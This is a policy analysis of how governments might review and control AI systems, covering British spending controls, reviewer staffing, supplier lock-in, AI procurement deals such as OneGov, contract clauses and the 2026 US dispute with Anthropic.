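The Government Digital Service (GDS) paper *Earned autonomy* describes how a department could qualify to approve its own low- and medium-rated projects. The department first rated its checking team against three sets of criteria, called good, better and best, and had to meet every criterion in the "better" set. It then sent GDS the result and a plan for keeping strong checks on the projects that most needed them. GDS could require more evidence before advising its minister, who made the decision.

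The department then spent at least three months on probation while GDS reviewed half of its decisions. If those decisions were consistently good, the minister could confirm the status. From then on, GDS checked a random 5% of cases and any others that looked unusual. A department whose decisions got worse went back on probation with an improvement plan and could lose the status. GDS stayed involved in every high-rated project.

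The probation period is the best part of this design, because the centre sees a department's real decisions before trusting it to make them alone. The 5% sample is weaker. If a department made 200 decisions a year and got ten wrong, to use invented figures, a 5% sample of ten cases would have about a 40% chance of including at least one mistake. Checking 40 cases would raise the chance to about 90%. An AI body could use a small sample for writing assistants and a much larger one for systems that affect people's income or freedom.

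In April 2026 most departments got more freedom than the best of them had under earned autonomy, without having to pass a test. A department can now approve even a high-risk project if it costs less than its Treasury limit and isn't novel, contentious or repercussive. According to the Office for Value for Money, the Treasury sets that limit partly on a department's financial management, its results, and how openly it shares its data. A department could do well on all of these without having anyone who can judge an algorithm.

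Some departments are keeping their checks anyway. The UK government playbook describes a new process at the justice ministry, with a brief early check, a more detailed second check and a third that runs continuously.

### From compulsion to support

Digital leaders elsewhere had also begun to prefer help to force. Ross (2020), in *Digital units*, reports on a London meeting of 27 of them from 16 countries. Chan Cheow Hoe, who led digital technology for Singapore's government, said his work was not about controlling agencies but about "giving them things to empower them". One agency had been quoted S$50 million and two and a half years for a grant management system. Chan's team adapted an existing product in six months and charged S$3 million. Savings like these give agencies a reason to cooperate without being ordered to.

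Singapore had kept its powers, however. A central committee still had to approve the business case and technical design of large purchases, and agencies that departed from the standards had to explain why. Chan also had nearly 700 staff in specialist centres and a prime minister interested in technology, and he admitted that agencies "tend to fall in line" when the prime minister agrees to something. His friendly approach probably worked partly because agencies knew he had this backing. The meeting was off the record, and speakers agreed afterwards to the quotes that Ross used, so the account may be too favourable to them.

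The best evidence for the lighter approach came from the British work and pensions department. Simon McKinnon, its technology chief, told the meeting that approvals cost more on average than the first two phases of a project, research and prototyping. The department then created a fund to pay for those phases, and decided only after the prototype whether a project deserved a full business case. An AI body could likewise let teams test a model on old data without a full review, as long as nobody uses the results to make decisions about people.

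Another leader complained about committees that study month-old risk ratings, and compared them to racegoers in the VIP enclosure who imagine they are riding the horse. AI reviewers would be in the same position if they read the supplier's description but never tested the system.

### Who could do the reviews

Few people in the British government can do that testing. About 5% of civil servants work in digital, data and cyber security roles, and the government wants 10% by 2030. In 2023 the figure was around 4.5%, against 8% to 12% in comparable industries, according to UKAuthority's *MPs raise alert over Whitehall digital skills shortage*. The share has grown by about half a percentage point in three years and would have to grow by five more points in the next four to meet the target. The real growth may be smaller, because the newer figure includes cyber security staff and the older one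 may not have counted all of them.

The government also doesn't know how many AI specialists it needs. In his July letter to MPs, Mian (2026) wrote, "We do not have clear AI demand forecasts", and promised a workforce strategy for the third quarter of 2026–27 and specialist pay reforms for the fourth. His eight programmes include apprenticeships, graduate entry, a scheme for experienced developers returning to work, and intensive machine learning courses for civil servants. The courses could produce some reviewers, but none of the programmes is mainly for people who check other teams' systems.

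The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in June 2026 that contractors accounted for 40% of digital staff costs and earned three times as much as civil servants. If both figures are right, fewer than one in five digital staff are contractors. The committee also found too few digital specialists in senior posts. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the Incubator for AI, told MPs that the people in charge of technical delivery were often career officials who had been "the director general of something else".

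The committee asked for a government chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary, six months after ministers had decided not to refill the lower-ranking post. It also asked for digital skills tests for future permanent secretaries. These would help an AI body indirectly, because a department head who understands an AI system's test results is less likely to treat the body's refusal as an attack.

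Pay is improving from a low base. The government raised its maximum pay for technical staff below the senior grades for the first time since 2016, to as much as £110,000 for jobs that are hard to fill. By May 2026, 36 organisations had adopted the pay framework, according to Beyond The Vote. According to Civil Service World's *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs*, Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, said the government would also replace 7,000 contractors and consultancy staff with civil servants. This would save up to £500 million a year, or about £71,000 for each person replaced.

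AI companies pay far more than £110,000, so an oversight body can't match their salaries. Gilbert advised offering enough that people "do not feel stupid for taking the job" and bringing in specialists for a fixed term. Singapore had another useful idea, a group for outstanding engineers who want to keep doing technical work rather than manage a team. In most of the British civil service, promotion means managing more people, which is a poor reward for someone who is good at finding faults in models.

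Other governments have the same shortage. In Global Government Forum's *People, skills, partners*, one senior leader said that competence "is not where we would want it to be", given how fast AI is moving.

### How many reviewers 600 systems need

An oversight body can estimate how many reviewers it needs from the hours of review work it expects each year. In a hypothetical example, departments have registered 600 AI systems, and 150 of them need a full review that takes 40 hours. That makes 6,000 hours of work a year. A reviewer has about 1,400 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, so the body needs about four reviewers.

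That estimate assumes the systems don't change. If suppliers update each of the 150 systems three times a year, and every update needs another full review, the body needs about seventeen. A quick test after each update would save much of this work.

| What the body reviews (invented figures) | Hours a year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 150 systems once | 6,000 | 4.3 |
| Each system once, with a full review after all three updates | 24,000 | 17.1 |
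| Each system once, with a four-hour test after each update and a full review for one update in five | 11,400 | 8.1 |

The assumed share of AI uses that need review is probably high, since American agencies put only about 12% of theirs in the high-impact category. The most doubtful assumption is that each review takes 40 hours. In the mid-2010s, GDS had eight people for about 500 requests a year, or at most 22 hours per request, and those reviewers didn't have to test anything. If a full review takes 80 hours, the number of reviewers doubles in the first two rows of the table and rises to 15 in the third.

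A yearly average also doesn't show peaks in workload. If departments submit half of the first reviews in the eight weeks before a budget deadline, the body needs fourteen people then, even without any updates. It could avoid most of this peak by giving each approval its own expiry date and by not tying reviews to the budget calendar, as Germany did.

Four people would be too few in any case, because the work needs expertise in statistics, security, law and the service itself, and one resignation would remove a quarter of the team. Eight is probably a sensible minimum for this caseload. Recruiting reviewers is harder than funding them. Even seventeen on £110,000 each would cost less than £2 million a year in salaries, which is small beside the £26 billion that the British public sector spends on digital technology.

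Earned autonomy would move review work from the centre to departments without reducing the total. If departments reviewed 100 of the 150 systems themselves, they would need nearly three full-time reviewers between them for the first reviews alone. A small department might need only a tenth of a reviewer, which is too little to fill a post. It makes more sense for small departments to share the central team, and for the few largest to earn the right to do their own reviews.

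### How departments avoid review

Maude documented how British departments got round the spending control by splitting projects and applying late. GDS later discouraged some other shortcuts through its triage questions. Urgent responses to a crisis got a higher rating, and so more scrutiny, as did many contracts awarded without competition or extended beyond their original terms. Closer scrutiny of urgent projects seems right, since people skip tests when they are rushed, but the review then has to be fast.

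An AI oversight body would face a version of each tactic. A department could register one system as three low-risk tools, call it a pilot for years, or submit it a week before launch. The body could review tools together if they feed the same decision, limit the length of pilots, and start the review period only when it has the test results, so that a late submission would delay the launch.

### When a department disagrees

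The published rules of the old British control described no way to appeal to anyone outside GDS and the Cabinet Office, so the organisation that had objected to a project also advised the minister who decided on it.

The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, now makes the decisions that still need central approval. Treasury officials can deal with simpler cases themselves. Harder ones go to a panel, where GDS supports the project team and gives its view. HM Treasury's *Letter from Chief Secretary to the Treasury* says that specialists will inform the advice "where appropriate", so the Treasury judges when it needs them.

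This gives departments a referee who is neither the buyer nor the digital unit. But the Treasury's main skill is judging costs, and whether a model treats foreign-born claimants fairly has little to do with cost. Ministers also have limited time. The Office for Value for Money estimated that the Chief Secretary considered 200 approvals worth less than £1 million each in a single year. It expects the reforms to cut the number of decisions reaching the minister by about 55%.

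GDS can't block projects below the limit, so a department that disagrees with it can carry on. If a department's overall performance is poor, the Treasury has three levels of response. The second can include telling Parliament and the National Audit Office, and the third can include formal performance measures against individual officials. Each level is supposed to have clear conditions for entering and leaving it. An AI body should copy that, so that a department that loses its autonomy knows how to get it back. But these measures deal with a department's conduct over time and wouldn't settle a dispute about one system.

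In Germany, the agreement behind the consent requirement lets the digital ministry decide alone which IT spending counts as essential. The BMDS slides set out ways to prevent disputes. Ministries can ask for a preliminary check at any time of year, and each has a named contact and regular meetings with the digital ministry. The slides don't mention an appeal. A minister whose project is refused can only take the matter to the cabinet, which settles disagreements between ministers under the German constitution. That may work for a large project, but few ministers would raise a £60,000 model in cabinet.

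Britain has a better procedure for disputes over spending. If an accounting officer thinks a minister's spending plan is poor value, the official can ask for a written direction. A minister who gives one takes responsibility for the decision. The government normally publishes the letter, and the auditors and MPs see it.

A similar rule would suit cases where the body refuses an AI system. Ministers could overrule the body, but only in a published letter that gave reasons and expired after a fixed time. A new system would stay off until the letter appeared. A department already using a disputed system would return to its previous method, unless stopping the system would put people in danger. Letting ministers overrule the body would also answer the complaint that an unelected official could stop a service that ministers had promised to voters.

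The weak point is that the department's own minister usually wants the system, and publicity may not deter a minister much if the people affected are unpopular, such as benefit claimants suspected of fraud. It would be safer to give the decision to a small committee of ministers from other departments, much as Canada requires ministers on its Treasury Board to approve the riskiest systems. If the body refused one in ten of the 150 systems and departments contested a third of the refusals, the committee would have only five disputes a year.

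### The finance ministry

The Treasury referees disputes in the British system, but Mike Bracken, GDS's first director, said in 2018 that alignment with it was "probably the biggest single problem" GDS had, according to Ross. He described Treasury officials as highly educated people who understood neither what digital technology could do nor how to fund it. Bracken had by then left government and ran a consultancy that advised other countries, and Ross's article includes no reply from the Treasury. But Maude came to a similar view as minister.

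GDS and the Treasury disagreed partly about the kind of money that digital work needs. Governments usually separate capital, which buys assets, from running budgets, which pay for staff. An online service needs running money every year because its team has to keep fixing and improving it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that only 43% to 46% of digital spending came from running budgets and wanted the share to be 75%. Alex Benay, a former chief technology officer of Canada, complained in 2019 that spending approvals suit projects with a fixed plan but work badly for those that change as the team learns.

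The same problem could cripple AI oversight. A finance ministry might readily pay for a register and a first round of reviews, since both look like projects with an end, but checking updates is a permanent cost. In the invented example, a body funded only for first reviews would have four staff, about half the number it needs even with quick tests, and would miss changes that suppliers make after approval.

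Finance ministries can be useful allies, though. Bracken named France, Uruguay and Mexico as countries whose finance ministries had taken up digital skills. Germany's finance ministry enforces refusals by leaving projects out of the budget, which no digital unit could do alone. An AI body should ask for the same help with expensive systems, but decide for itself whether a system is safe and fair. It would still need its own power to stop free systems, because a finance ministry can't withhold money that nobody has requested.

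## Preventing suppliers from setting the terms

A free AI system falls outside the finance ministry's control, and it can also make a review body's refusal harder to carry out. If 30,000 officials rely on an assistant every day, a body that finds a serious fault in it can't switch it off without stopping much of their work. Its power to refuse therefore depends on whether the department could manage without the supplier. Vendor capture removes that ability, usually over several years and without anyone choosing it.

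### How a department loses its choice

Supplier capture usually starts with a shortage of expertise. A department with few people who understand a technology can't describe precisely what it needs, so it relies on suppliers to tell it. This can happen even in departments that have specialists. In the National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025), several departmental technology chiefs said colleagues sometimes consulted them only after agreeing a business case or signing a contract. When specialists asked for requirements that would keep a system secure or easy to maintain, commercial teams sometimes removed those requirements to save money.

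A department that can't tell how to divide a project into separate pieces of work will find it easier to give everything to one firm on a long contract. The supplier then learns how the department works, while the department's own staff move on to other work. Officials told the auditors that departments put a lot of effort into awarding contracts and too little into managing them.

The department's data builds up in the supplier's formats, and other systems connect through interfaces the supplier designed. A rival would have to convert the data and rebuild the connections, so it may not bid when the contract ends. If nobody else bids, the department renews with the same firm.

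The cost of switching lets a supplier charge more than its rivals. Suppose a rival would charge £1.5 million a year, but moving to it would cost £3 million (the figures here are invented). Over a three-year contract, the move adds £1 million a year to the rival's price, so the current supplier can charge up to £2.5 million a year, two-thirds more than the rival, before the department would save money by leaving. If the department had secured usable copies of its data and good documentation, and the move cost only £600,000, the limit would be £1.7 million a year.

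Shorter contracts don't stop suppliers from setting the terms. If moving to a new supplier costs £3 million, that adds £1.5 million a year to a two-year contract, so the current supplier could charge up to that much more than a rival each year. A department that expects to keep the new supplier for longer can spread the cost over more years, but an official with a fixed budget may consider only the next contract.

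### Britain's limits on contracts

After 2010 the British government focused on limiting the size and length of IT contracts. In January 2014 the Cabinet Office published "red lines" for these contracts. Departments could not sign a contract worth more than £100 million without an exceptional reason. Contracts could no longer be extended automatically, and new hosting contracts could last two years at most. A firm that provided a service could not also be the systems integrator in the same part of government, which stopped it from overseeing its own work. GDS could enforce these rules through the spending control.

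The government also made it easier for small firms to sell to it. G-Cloud, which opened in 2012, was an online catalogue of cloud services that later became part of GDS's Digital Marketplace. A firm applied once to join the catalogue and published its prices, and any public body could then buy from it without running a full tender. In the early years, about half of G-Cloud's sales by value went to small and medium-sized firms. The Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying agency, later took over the marketplace.

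These measures helped to reduce departments' dependence on the old integrators. The tax authority, for example, broke up its Aspire contract and brought some of the work in-house. But the measures did much less to reduce the cost of switching suppliers, and departments were starting to rent computing from a few very large firms.

In March 2026 the same tax authority signed a ten-year, £472 million contract with Amazon Web Services, the only bidder, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The contract is nearly five times the value the 2014 rules normally allowed, and five times as long as they allowed for hosting. It is still far smaller than Aspire, and cloud customers can usually adjust what they buy, but the department had no competing price to compare it with.

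### Cloud and data platforms

Three companies provide more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure. The National Audit Office doubts that departments can switch between them at will, because the services differ technically and few staff know several of them. It quotes research by the competition regulator in which customers compared switching to moving house. Using more than one provider for the same service adds cost and complexity, and avoiding a provider's special features means giving up some of the cloud's benefits.

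Some dependence on a cloud provider is therefore reasonable, as long as the government bargains hard before it commits. The auditors found little sign of such bargaining. Just 15 officials managed relations with the 19 largest digital suppliers. Several suppliers had signed memoranda of understanding with the government, agreeing to treat all departments as one customer and give volume discounts. But officials couldn't forecast what departments would buy, which weakened their case for a discount. Microsoft's three-year memorandum expired in April 2024 before the two sides had agreed new terms. The government, which could hardly have threatened to stop using Microsoft's software, extended the old terms for a short time.

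In June 2025 the Committee of Public Accounts found no central record of spending on digital suppliers, according to Computer Weekly's *Whitehall fails to recognise digital procurement challenge, says PAC*. The usual estimate of £14 billion a year came from outside the government. Ministers were setting up a Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence, with 24 experts, to improve matters. Dunton's (2025) *MPs 'must wait' for answers to concerns about departments' tech procurement* reports that in September 2025 ministers told MPs to wait until December for detailed answers.

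By May 2026 the government considered six of the committee's recommendations closed. According to its progress report, which the committee published as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), more than 5,000 commercial staff had completed some digital training. Generalist commercial staff would lead on the largest suppliers, while the new centre, part of GDS, would deal with small and growing firms. GDS would still set the technical requirements, but this division puts the centre's specialists in charge of the relationships that pose the least risk to the government and leaves Microsoft and Amazon to the generalists.

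In their reply, *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), MPs said they were "not yet reassured" that the work was finished. Officials still hadn't told them what share of the commercial workforce had digital expertise. The committee set a deadline of 2 July, and the government's next letter is dated 10 July.

The government's main plan is to pool its cloud purchasing. It expects its National Cloud Infrastructure Procurement to cover contracts worth £10 billion to £40 billion over ten years, but has delayed completing the award from December 2025 to April 2027. A deal of that size would give the government more influence over prices and terms, but would also be very hard to leave.

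### A break clause that nobody could use

A clear recent example of lock-in is the Federated Data Platform, which connects patient and hospital data across the English health service. NHS England awarded the contract to the American company Palantir in 2023. It is worth up to £330 million over seven years, and the government can use a break clause in February 2027.

In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to use the clause and publish a costed exit plan by the end of the year. The MPs rejected the idea that only Palantir could do the work, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. Ministers decided in November not to use the clause. A review had concluded that changing provider within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times story cited in Novara Media's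 *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

That conclusion was probably right, because it was already too late to replace the supplier by February 2027. The health minister, James Frith, told MPs that a new tender would begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. On that estimate, the government would have had to start a tender by August 2025, and earlier still to leave time for moving the data.

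The new plan also leaves little time. If the two-year extension runs from February 2027, a tender that begins in July 2027 would finish about a month before the contract ends. Any delay would create pressure for another extension. Frith promised that the next contract would use open standards and wouldn't tie the NHS to one technology, but he didn't say whether Palantir could bid. A break clause is useful only if someone is responsible for preparing for it and has a deadline for starting a tender.

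The same MPs wanted GDS to publish a strategy for ending lock-in, with targets for using more suppliers. They also asked for a public dashboard listing the value, licence terms and break clauses of cloud contracts. The dashboard is probably the most useful idea, because anyone could see which break clauses were coming up.

Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, doubted that more than a handful of the committee's recommendations would become policy. In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem*, he also argues that government depends more on the software on every civil servant's desk than on Palantir. He has a point, since Palantir attracts attention partly because of its founders' politics, while departments renew their Microsoft licences with little public debate.

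### France and foreign suppliers

France has treated the problem as one of national control. In October 2025 the Court of Accounts reported on the sovereignty of the state's civilian IT systems. Its examples included the Health Data Hub, a platform for medical research that the government put on Microsoft's cloud in 2019. Ministers promised in 2020 to move it, but it was still there five years later. The Court also found that ministries made too little use of two clouds the state had built, and it called for a timetable for moving officials to office software that meets the state's requirements.

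The state responded in April 2026, when DINUM announced that it would replace Windows with Linux on its own computers. It also asked every ministry for a plan by the autumn to reduce its dependence on suppliers outside Europe, including for AI. DINUM is small and full of technical staff, so its switch to Linux will be weak evidence of how a ministry with 100,000 computers would manage. From January 2027, DINUM's successor, Ariane, will have the power to make shared tools compulsory, which will matter more.

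Replacing foreign suppliers would protect a government against sanctions or American demands for data. It wouldn't end lock-in, because a French or British firm that holds a ministry's data in its own format is just as hard to leave. British MPs mixed the aims of avoiding foreign control and ending lock-in when their plan to reduce dependence called for a fixed share of technology spending to go to British firms.

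### AI for a dollar

AI companies have found a quicker way to become hard to replace, by offering their products to government at nominal prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, began to announce such deals under a programme called OneGov. The deals began to expire in the autumn of 2026.

| Product | First offer | What followed |
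|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for a year | From October 2026, half price for what agencies use, until the end of 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1, extended by a month to the end of October 2026 | 40% off what agencies use, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency for a year, extended to 15 November 2026 | Extended again |

Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports that GSA credits its AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how much agencies would have bought at full price. But the new terms are better than a typical renewal with a dominant supplier, because OpenAI dropped a $15 monthly fee per user and agencies don't have to commit to any spending.

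Agencies will now pay for every use. In an invented example, an agency has 20,000 staff. Nine in ten cost $2 a month each after the discount, and the rest, who use AI heavily, cost $30 each. The yearly bill is about $1.15 million, compared with $1 the year before, and heavy users account for nearly two-thirds of it. If their number doubles, the bill rises to about $1.8 million. Analysts cited in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) say suppliers also disclose too little about how they count usage for customers to predict such costs.

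The US health department shows how quickly dependence can develop. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, when the tool cost almost nothing. On 19 October 2026, with the cheap deal about to end, it gave notice that it intended to buy Claude without competition while it prepared a tender. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, although several companies sell tools that do all of these.

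Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). She said the claim that only one supplier would do was a questionable reason to skip competition. The department's experience supports her. When the White House ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products earlier in 2026, the department's drug regulator started moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. So part of the department could change supplier when it had to, although it may not have been easy.

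A token price also makes a tool hard to evaluate. An agency that tries a tool for a year at $1 learns whether staff like it, but not whether it is worth its real cost. An oversight body could require a written exit plan before any free or nearly free system reaches more than, say, 1,000 users. The plan would name at least one alternative and state the expected cost after the offer ends.

Britain has instead signed memoranda of understanding with AI companies, including one with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. These are statements of intent to work together, for example on using AI in public services, and aren't legally binding. They don't commit the government to buy anything or give it rights to test a product or recover its data. A company with a memorandum may help officials shape a project that it later bids for. But the National Audit Office found that British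 officials talk to suppliers too little before they buy, often because commercial teams consider it risky. Early talks are useful if rivals get the same access and officials publish a record of what they discussed.

### The clauses a review body needs

The White House warned about lock-in in April 2025, four months before the first $1 deals, when it issued a purchasing memo, M-25-22, alongside its memo on high-impact AI. Agencies should write contracts that let them move their data and models elsewhere, require suppliers to pass on the knowledge needed to run a system, and make prices clear. A supplier may not train its commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent, and should give notice before it adds new AI features. The memo applies to purchases from the autumn of 2025 and excludes national security systems.

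GSA has since turned some of these aims into a standard contract clause. Contracting officers could use the final version from the start of October 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, through which many agencies buy, and a June draft defined government data to include both what officials type into a model and what the model produces. That definition is useful because a department needs both to investigate a complaint.

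| Contract term | What a review body needs it for | A real example | What the example misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Checking results, including by group | GSA's clause lets the government test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety | It is written for large language models, so a tool that ranks benefit claims may fall outside it |
| Notice of model changes | Retesting a new version before it affects people | GSA's clause gives suppliers seven days to report a change that makes a model materially worse | The supplier judges whether the change made it worse |
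| Logs | Working out what happened in one person's case | The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months | It covers only logs under the user's control |
| Export of data | Moving to another supplier | M-25-22 tells agencies to seek portable data and models | It sets no standard format |
| Exit | Switching a system off without breaking a service | GSA's clause makes a supplier liable for removal costs if the agency ends the contract for cause | The liability stops at 25% of the order's value |

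The clause on model changes is the weakest. The supplier in the earlier fraud example believed its update was more accurate, so GSA's wording would not have required it to report the change, even though the update picked far more foreign-born claimants. The seven-day reporting window also means a new version can affect people before the agency hears about it. A review body should ask for advance notice of every change so that it can run its quick test before the new version is used.

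The limit on exit costs has a similar gap. On a $400,000 order, the supplier would pay at most $100,000, which may cover much of the work. On a deal like Google's, at 47 cents per agency, it would pay about 12 cents. Liability should depend on how many people use a system, or on the likely cost of replacing it.

A department should require its supplier to send it a copy of the logs every day, so that it still has its records if the supplier goes out of business or the two sides fall out. It should also practise leaving, because otherwise it won't really know whether it can. Once a year it could export its data, load it into another product and check whether the result is usable, much as organisations test their backups.

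Suppliers will object that such terms raise their costs, and some of the objections are fair. GSA's second draft drew more than 75 comments, with Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics, and one complaint was that it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then relaxed the rules for fully open models and applied subcontractor duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, but it kept the government's right to test. A small department would probably have had to drop that right too, or accept the supplier's standard contract.

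### What central buying adds and risks

The best argument for buying centrally is that GSA can insist on one clause for every agency that uses its contracts, and a supplier that refuses loses access to a very large customer. An office with 50 staff gets the same protection as the tax authority. The new agreement with OpenAI also requires the company to give GSA data on how much the government uses ChatGPT, according to a summary of the official terms in Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). A review body could compare such figures with the AI inventory to find departments using tools they haven't registered.

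However, a central deal can put the same product in every department at once, so that a fault or price rise affects them all. OneGov reduces this risk by offering several suppliers and requiring no minimum purchase, whereas a ten-year contract with one cloud company would increase it.

The centre should therefore standardise the terms and leave departments a choice of suppliers. For important services, departments should also know which alternative product they would use. The people who negotiate discounts should not review systems, for the same reason that the people who promote AI should not. A review body could set the contract clauses on testing, logs and exit, while the buying agency handles prices.

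### When a government drops a supplier

A central buyer can use its leverage over suppliers for bad reasons as well as good ones. In 2026, the US government's dispute with Anthropic became the best-documented example of how far a buyer can push that leverage.

Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to be able to use AI for any lawful purpose. The table draws on the appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) and on FedScoop's reporting.

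| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses to accept it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk; three days later his department orders its removal within 180 days |
| 27 August | A district judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court upholds the exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one |
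| 19 October | The health department announces that it intends to buy Claude without competition |
| 27 October | GSA announces a new discount agreement for Claude |

The defence department had a serious argument, which anyone worried about vendor capture should recognise. A private company was deciding what an elected government could do with a tool it had paid for, in matters the law already covered, and could have changed its limits later. The court's majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk.

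A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, but the government went much further. It ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, including agencies that had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The drug regulator had to start moving its chatbot off Anthropic's products because of a dispute about warfare. Hegseth also directed military contractors to boycott the company.

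The district judge, Rita Lin, concluded that the government's stated security concerns were not sincere, partly because the administration was itself using Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model. She cancelled the boycott directive and the designation under one law. The appeals court considered a separate designation under a 2018 procurement security law, so the two rulings don't directly contradict each other.

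Officials contradicted each other about Anthropic. On 2 September the commerce secretary said that the company and the government were "in tune together", but a day later a senior defence official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that other companies might avoid working with it for fear of becoming the next target. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

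Fear of exclusion would also damage oversight. A reporting duty like the one in GSA's clause depends on suppliers admitting that their model has got worse, and a company will be slower to do so if it might lose every government customer at once for reasons unrelated to the fault.

Political favouritism towards a supplier is harder to document. British MPs asked the defence ministry to explain why it gave Palantir a £240 million contract without competition, but an uncompetitive award does not prove favouritism. The health department's notice about Claude looks more like a choice made for convenience. Governments do openly prefer suppliers by nationality. M-25-22 encourages agencies to buy American AI, and GSA included the same preference in an early draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A published rule of this kind can at least be challenged,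 unlike a minister's private preference for one firm.

A review body needs the power to suspend a product, but a politician could misuse it. GSA's June draft clause let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with its performance problems. The final clause allows suspension "at any time" and lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The June wording was better for oversight because it tied suspension to a fault the supplier could fix. The review body should have to publish the test result behind each suspension and lift the suspension once the product passes. If ministers want to exclude a company for its views or its refusal to accept a contract term, they should have to do so under another law, in their own name.
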